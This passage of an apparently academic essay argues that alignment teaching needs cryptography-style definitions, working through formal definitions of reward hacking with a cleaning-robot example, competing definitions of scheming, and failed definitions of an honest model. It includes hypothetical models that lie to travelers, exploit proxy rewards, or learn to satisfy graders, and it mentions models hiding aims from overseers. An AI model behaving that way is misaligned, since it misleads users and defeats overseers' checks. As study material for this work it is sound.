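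$$\tfrac12(1-p)(10) + \tfrac12\,p\,(-8) = 5 - 9p,$$

and the robot should still wait as long as $p$ is below $\tfrac49$. A teacher can mark every step. But the calculation assumes that the owner's interests are a number the owner knows, which is one of the things people disagree about when they define alignment.

In Katz and Lindell's exercise on the Vigenère cipher, students calculate how often an adversary wins the experiment that defines security, so the answer follows directly from the definition. The alignment exercises with clear answers instead test the surrounding mathematics and programming. When students study alignment itself, as Pepe did, the result depends on a judge's score, and another judge might score it differently.

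## What alignment teaching materials would need to fix shared definitions

Alignment courses give students readings, projects and some exercises, but hardly any way to check an answer about alignment against a definition. The cryptography textbooks made such checks possible with five things:

- a definition that says what counts as a break and what the adversary can do
- counterexamples that defeat weaker definitions
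- results proved or measured against the definition
- problems whose answers a student can check
- a way to revise the definition when it misses a failure

A field can start on this list long before it has a textbook. Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 paper already had a definition, examples of how weaker standards fail, and a proof.

### What counts as a failure, and what testers may do

In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), Rogaway advises authors to say what kind of thing they are defining before saying what makes it good. By his definition, a function that turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros is a pseudorandom generator, but a terrible one according to a separate measure of quality.

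Writers on alignment often don't specify what is being aligned and with what. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) compare definitions on these two points and find disagreement on both. Some researchers want a model's measurable behavior to match its developers' intentions. Others want a deployed system, including the way people use it, to meet some standard of social good. Still others worry about what much more capable systems will try to bring about. An author has to choose among these before defining what counts as a break.

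A textbook author could define alignment by a system's behavior rather than its goals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that much current research does this because scientists don't know whether today's systems have coherent goals. Its working definition of alignment is "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". But people can decide what they intended after they have seen the result. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) therefore asks for a target fixed in advance. The chosen-plaintext experiment fixes its target this way, since the challenger tosses the coin before the adversary guesses. Testers could similarly write down which actions will count as failures before they run an AI system.

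In research on scheming, the equivalent of the adversary's powers is what testers may tell the model. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), some papers count harmful behavior as scheming even if the prompt asked for it. Others require the model to choose the harmful step itself in pursuit of a goal that the prompt gives only indirectly, and others emphasize harmful behavior that nothing in the prompt encourages. The same model could count as scheming under the most permissive rule but not under the strictest, just as a cipher can resist an eavesdropper but fail against a chosen-plaintext attack. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for incidents in public posts, excludes behavior that users provoked by jailbreaking unless the AI went beyond what the prompt was engineered to produce.

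Definitions also need careful wording. *SchemeArena* (2026) tells its evaluator that a scheming agent "pursues long-term or misaligned objectives", potentially with concealment. An assistant that openly helps someone save for retirement fits that description because it pursues a long-term objective. The evaluator works from detailed rubric scores, which may well exclude this case, but a student who learned only the sentence would learn a definition that wrongly includes it.

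### A strict definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking is closer to a shared definition, because researchers have defined it mathematically. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy is the reward they use in training. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

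$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. The set $\Pi$ corresponds to the adversary's powers, since it contains every policy that training might produce. The definition doesn't assume that training finds the best policy or takes any particular route.

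Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot chooses among the eight fixed plans, one for each set of rooms. A plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which is enough to offset leaving the kitchen dirty.

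Now let the robot act at random. Compare these two policies under the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom:

- Clean only the attic. The proxy gives 1 and the true reward is 1.
- Clean all three rooms with probability $\frac{5}{12}$, and otherwise none. The proxy gives $\frac{10}{12}$ on average and the true reward is $\frac{15}{12}$.

The proxy prefers the first policy and the owner prefers the second, so the pair is hackable after all.

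The number $\frac{5}{12}$ comes from a general proof. Cleaning everything is best under both rewards, and cleaning nothing is worst. Mixing the two with the right probability therefore matches the value of any policy. To match the attic-only policy, the mixture must clean everything with probability $\frac13$ under the true reward and $\frac12$ under the proxy. Any mixture in between, such as $\frac{5}{12}$, is better than the attic-only policy under one reward and worse under the other. This happens whenever the two probabilities differ for some policy. If they never differ, both rewards rank all policies in the same order. (If no policy is best under both rewards, the pair is hackable anyway, because each reward prefers its own favorite.)

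So over all policies, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards give the same ranking, or if one of them is indifferent between all policies. The paper's abstract mentions only the second exception, a slip that a textbook author would need to correct. The argument above uses policies that remember an initial coin toss, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that look only at the current situation. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, but considering only a finite list of policies does. If the list contains at least two really different policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that doesn't give exactly the same ranking and isn't indifferent between all the policies on the list.

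They concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It takes into account the policy of a dishwashing robot that neglects the dishes and solves climate change, although nobody would find that policy by training on clean dishes. A proxy that is hackable under the definition may also never lead to actual hacking.

### A definition with a baseline

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that some realistic proxies could meet. They compare everything with a base policy $\pi_0$ (also called a reference policy), such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive in the situations and actions that occur under $\pi_0$. The proxy $\tilde R$ is hackable for a true reward $R$ if

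$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_0, R) \quad\text{for some } \pi \text{ that maximizes } J(\pi, \tilde R).$$

In one simulation, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter journeys. The trained cars block the highway's on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the highway but leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely.

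Suppose the cleaning robot from the earlier example has the proxy that ignores the kitchen, and its base policy cleans each room with probability one half. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about 0.82, and the base policy earns an average true reward of 1.5. Every policy that maximizes the proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, so it earns at least 2. The proxy is therefore not hackable, although it is hackable under the stricter definition if all policies count.

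With a better base policy, the proxy becomes hackable. If the robot already cleans the whole house 90 percent of the time and does nothing otherwise, it earns an average true reward of 2.7. Maximizing the proxy may lead it to skip the kitchen every time, which lowers the true reward to 2. This can happen even though the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is exactly 1 under the base policy, since the robot always cleans everything or nothing.

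| Definition | What the author chose | Is the proxy that ignores the kitchen hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | the eight fixed plans | no |
| Skalse and colleagues | all policies | yes |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | a base policy that cleans each room half the time | no |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | a base policy that cleans everything 90 percent of the time | yes |

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a useful bound. For any policy $\pi$ that never does anything the base policy never does,

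$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behavior is from the base policy's. Suppose the base policy cleans each room half the time, while the new one always cleans the attic and the bedroom and cleans the kitchen half the time. The new policy uses two plans with probability $\frac12$ each, and the base policy gave each of them $\frac18$. The ratio is 4, and subtracting 1 gives $\chi^2 = 3$. The formula then guarantees a gain of at least 0.44 rooms over the base policy, and the actual gain is 1.

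The bound suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for differing from the base policy. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The true reward was $-72.6$ thousand for the base policy, $-599$ thousand after training on the proxy alone, and $-47.6$ thousand after training with the penalty.

Their experiment on language models had no true reward to measure, so they used a large reward model in its place and a smaller one as the proxy. They didn't train a policy on the large model for comparison, because with enough optimization the policy could hack that model too. The result is still informative, but they were measuring one proxy against another, as Pepe did when he used a language model to score alignment.

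### Which definition to teach

Rogaway prefers simple, pessimistic definitions for basic tools, provided that real schemes can meet them. For example, a block cipher must look like a random permutation, and the Advanced Encryption Standard seems to satisfy this requirement. The strict definition of reward hacking fails this test when it covers all policies, since hardly any useful proxy can meet its requirement. It is more useful for proving an impossibility result, like Shannon's theorem that perfect secrecy needs long keys.

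A textbook could therefore teach the two definitions in the order that Katz and Lindell use for encryption, starting with the one that is too demanding and then relaxing it. This order is sound for the robot's single decision, because any proxy that is unhackable over all policies (and isn't indifferent between them) is also safe under the baseline definition. The textbook's author would still have to choose a baseline, and an incompetent one would make almost any proxy look safe.

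Either definition would also settle disputes among current teaching materials. The coin experiment wouldn't count as reward hacking, because its proxy and true reward were identical. Skalse and colleagues count reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

Researchers haven't converged on one definition of reward hacking, though. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the 2022 definition "canonical" but proves a proxy unhackable relative to just two policies, the best policy for the repaired reward and a reference policy. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) cites the same definition but describes hacking as exploiting "loopholes" with poor results, without formally defining loopholes or poor results. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds "linguistic reward hacking", in which a model satisfies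 the literal wording of a written grading rule but violates its meaning.

The cleaning robot example provides problems that a teacher can mark. Students could find two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders, or a base policy that changes the result. This would give them practice with the definition itself, which exercises in current alignment courses seldom do. But it couldn't teach them how to write down the true reward for anything more complicated than a three-room house.

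### Five attempts to define an honest model

Katz and Lindell's five answers about encryption suggest how to teach a word like "honest". The following sequence of student answers is invented. It concerns a model that answers travelers' questions at a railway station.

Defining an honest model as one that says only true things misclassifies two kinds of cases. Suppose a model believes that a train leaves at 9:00 and tells a traveler 9:30 so that the traveler will miss it. If, unknown to the model, the train is running half an hour late, the statement is true and the model counts as honest, although it meant to deceive. A model that repeats a misprinted timetable in good faith counts as dishonest. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) has formal terms for both cases, "erroneous lie" and "erroneous truth".

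Under one definition, a model is honest if it never says anything it believes to be false. A model that repeats a misprinted train time it believes is correct is then still honest, while a model that gives a time it believes is wrong, so that a traveler will miss the train, is lying. But a model that answers every question with "Trains run on rails" also meets this definition.

If a model counts as honest whenever it answers every question with what it believes, an honest model can still mislead. Suppose a traveler who has said she is going to York asks whether there is a train at 9:00. The model believes there is one and that it doesn't stop at York. It answers "yes", and she boards the wrong train.

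Suppose a model counts as honest if its examiners would never judge any of its answers false or misleading. If the examiners rely on a stopped clock, a model that knows the right time can pass by giving the time on the clock.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, address this last kind of failure by proving that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest model. In their example, developers train a model to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. They can't see whether the sun was shining, so they can't check answers about sunshine. Even if the graders make no mistakes in training, a model that predicts what they would accept can do as well there as a model that reports its beliefs. Training on behavior alone may still produce an honest model, but to guarantee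 one, developers would need something more, such as evidence about the model's internal workings.

The last definition separates the model's belief from its answer. A model is honest if, in every conversation of a stated kind, it reports what it believes and doesn't expect the report to mislead. Examiners must have established the belief independently. This definition handles all the earlier examples, but it still needs a method for establishing what a model believes.

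*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by eliciting a model's belief, checking that the model holds it consistently, and comparing it with what the model says. It scores accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86 percent for accuracy and 69 percent for honesty under pressure on these measures, so a test of knowledge alone would have missed much of the dishonesty. However, a model that told the same lie whenever anyone asked would get full marks for honesty. Friedl and colleagues avoid this by representing beliefs as a causal model of the world, which lets them prove theorems, but they acknowledge that real systems may not have beliefs that anyone can interpret.

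So the sequence ends with a definition that students can criticize and an unsolved research problem. Katz and Lindell's sequence ends better because its fifth answer needs only a small repair.

### Rogaway's case for exporting definitions

Rogaway thinks definitions could transform other fields as they transformed cryptography. In 2004 he guessed this about other areas of computer science but said he had "no particular evidence" for it. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012), he still only suspected it. All his detailed examples of success come from computer science, mostly from cryptography.

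Rogaway's strongest examples show that definitions are useful even without proofs. Until about 2000, nobody had defined encryption that also detects tampering. People assumed they could get both by combining an encryption method with a method for detecting tampering, but some combinations don't work. In 2001 the US National Security Agency proposed an efficient scheme for doing both. Rogaway and others each broke it within hours. He says he isn't skilled at attacking schemes and credits his success to knowing the definition.

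He recommends looking for practices that have no theory yet, since practitioners don't usually work on pointless problems. Researchers had collected many examples of reward hacking, for instance, before anyone defined it formally.

Rogaway also describes how definitions get repaired. He and Bellare had defined security for protocols that give two parties a shared key for one conversation. In their definition, the adversary was shown either the real key or a random one and had to tell which it was, without asking any more questions. Charles Rackoff found a protocol that met this definition but was unsafe for some uses of the key, so Bellare and Rogaway let the adversary keep asking questions. Rackoff could find the flaw without a real attack, by checking whether the definition gave people what they wanted. The baseline definition of reward hacking came about in a similar way, when Laidlaw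 and colleagues found the older one too restrictive.

Repairing a definition this way depends on knowing when a result is bad. Rackoff could show that a protocol was unsafe, and everyone would agree. But people who disagree about whether a chatbot should write a cruel message may also disagree about whether a definition that permits it needs repair.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

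Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a structure that resembles a security proof more closely than anything in the current courses. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system can affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

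The specification defines what counts as a break, and the world model defines the situations in which the system must avoid one. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computing time.

Like Katz and Lindell, they argue that tests alone are not enough. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles, but that estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

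A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model has left out something important. The overall chance of harm could then be as high as about 1 percent, and a better verifier wouldn't reduce it. The proofs about smart cards failed in this way because their models left out power consumption.

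In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate prediction doesn't make a world model safe, since errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. The world models in guaranteed safe AI would be exposed to the same errors, though Yu doesn't criticize that approach. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using several world models at once and overestimating possible effects where they can. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents could learn models that can be formally analyzed, and cites early methods whose errors researchers can measure.

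The specification may be even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a rule that an AI system should never do anything that might plausibly harm a person, and admit that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalize in general. They want society to decide which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation. A textbook could use their structure for small examples with agreed rules, but it couldn't provide society's agreement on acceptable risks.

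### Whether there is one property to define

Perhaps nobody can define alignment because the word has several meanings, which Jha and colleagues argue can conflict. A chatbot that hallucinates less is better at doing what users ask and spreads less misinformation. But people who worry about AI systems taking control may object, since a more capable system that better understands its situation could be better at hiding its aims from its overseers.

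*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes to reduce alignment to generalization, roughly whether what a model learned in training carries over to new cases. One of its examples is a program that passes every test but has a bug on an untested input. The reduction works best where correctness has an exact standard, such as a sound proof checker. It doesn't obviously help when people want different things from the same model.

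Cryptographers define security separately for encryption, signatures and other tasks. An alignment textbook could likewise define honesty and reward hacking separately, and use "alignment" only as the name of the subject. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) takes a similarly narrow approach. For systems that classify cases, such as X-rays with and without pneumonia, it treats as separate questions whether training produces the model that the chosen objective calls for and whether that objective leads to the decisions that serve the user best.

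This answers the objection only in part. A scheme for keeping messages private doesn't become worse because somebody else wants signatures, but the aims that Jha and colleagues describe apply to the same system and can conflict. Even in cryptography, combining privacy with protection against tampering required a new definition. An alignment textbook that defined each property separately would still need to explain what a system should do when it can't satisfy them all.

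### Writing the textbook now

Some people who have tried to write an AI safety textbook admit that a bad one could lock in the wrong definitions, questions and priorities, and that textbooks usually come after normal science. They still think it is worth the risk, because newcomers face a growing number of articles and posts that nobody has condensed. They would publish chapters online as they finish them, have experts review them, and revise them as researchers learn more. They treat Nielsen and Chuang's early book on quantum computing as a precedent.

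Skeptics answer that alignment has no common foundations to put in a textbook's opening chapters. Someone who studies how an AI system can reason about a world that contains it needs different basics from someone who studies how to learn people's preferences. A textbook would either leave out large parts of the field or become a list of approaches. Most textbooks also avoid research from the past ten years, because its importance isn't clear yet.

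A textbook that sets out three rival definitions of scheming wouldn't give readers a shared one, but it would at least teach them to ask which definition a paper uses. Defenders of an early textbook also have good reasons for writing one. They point out that psychology textbooks often present several incompatible theories, with the evidence for each. Authors could also write one book per approach, and writing might itself help the field see which ideas matter.

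Rogaway gives an example of a taught definition doing harm. A hash function shortens any string to, say, 160 bits, so some pairs of strings must have the same output. Cryptographers wanted to say that no efficient program can find such a pair. But for any given function there is a very short program that prints one, even if nobody knows how to write it. In 1987 Ivan Damgård concluded that a rigorous theory had to deal with families of hash functions. Rogaway read this as a student and thought it beyond dispute, although the functions in practical use did not belong to families. In 2006 he pointed out that a theorem could instead give an explicit procedure for turning an attack on a protocol into two strings with the same output. People had missed this earlier only because they had learned the subject another way.

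The harm was limited because engineers kept using single hash functions. A premature definition of honesty could do more damage if companies trained models to meet it. Friedl and colleagues describe the danger that a model learns to satisfy its graders. This is a reason to print the known counterexamples beside each definition and to leave some words undefined for now. An author could already write a chapter on reward hacking with theorems and exercises. A chapter on honesty could present the failed attempts at a definition and the current tests. A chapter on scheming could present little more than the competing definitions and cases that distinguish them.

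Online revision would make mistakes easier to correct, but two readers of the same book could then learn different definitions. Cryptography students had this problem with notes that changed in the middle of term. Rogaway tells authors to state a definition in full whenever they use it, because the work they cite may exist in several versions and small differences can matter. A textbook that changes every few months would need dated versions, and readers who use its definitions would need to state them in full.
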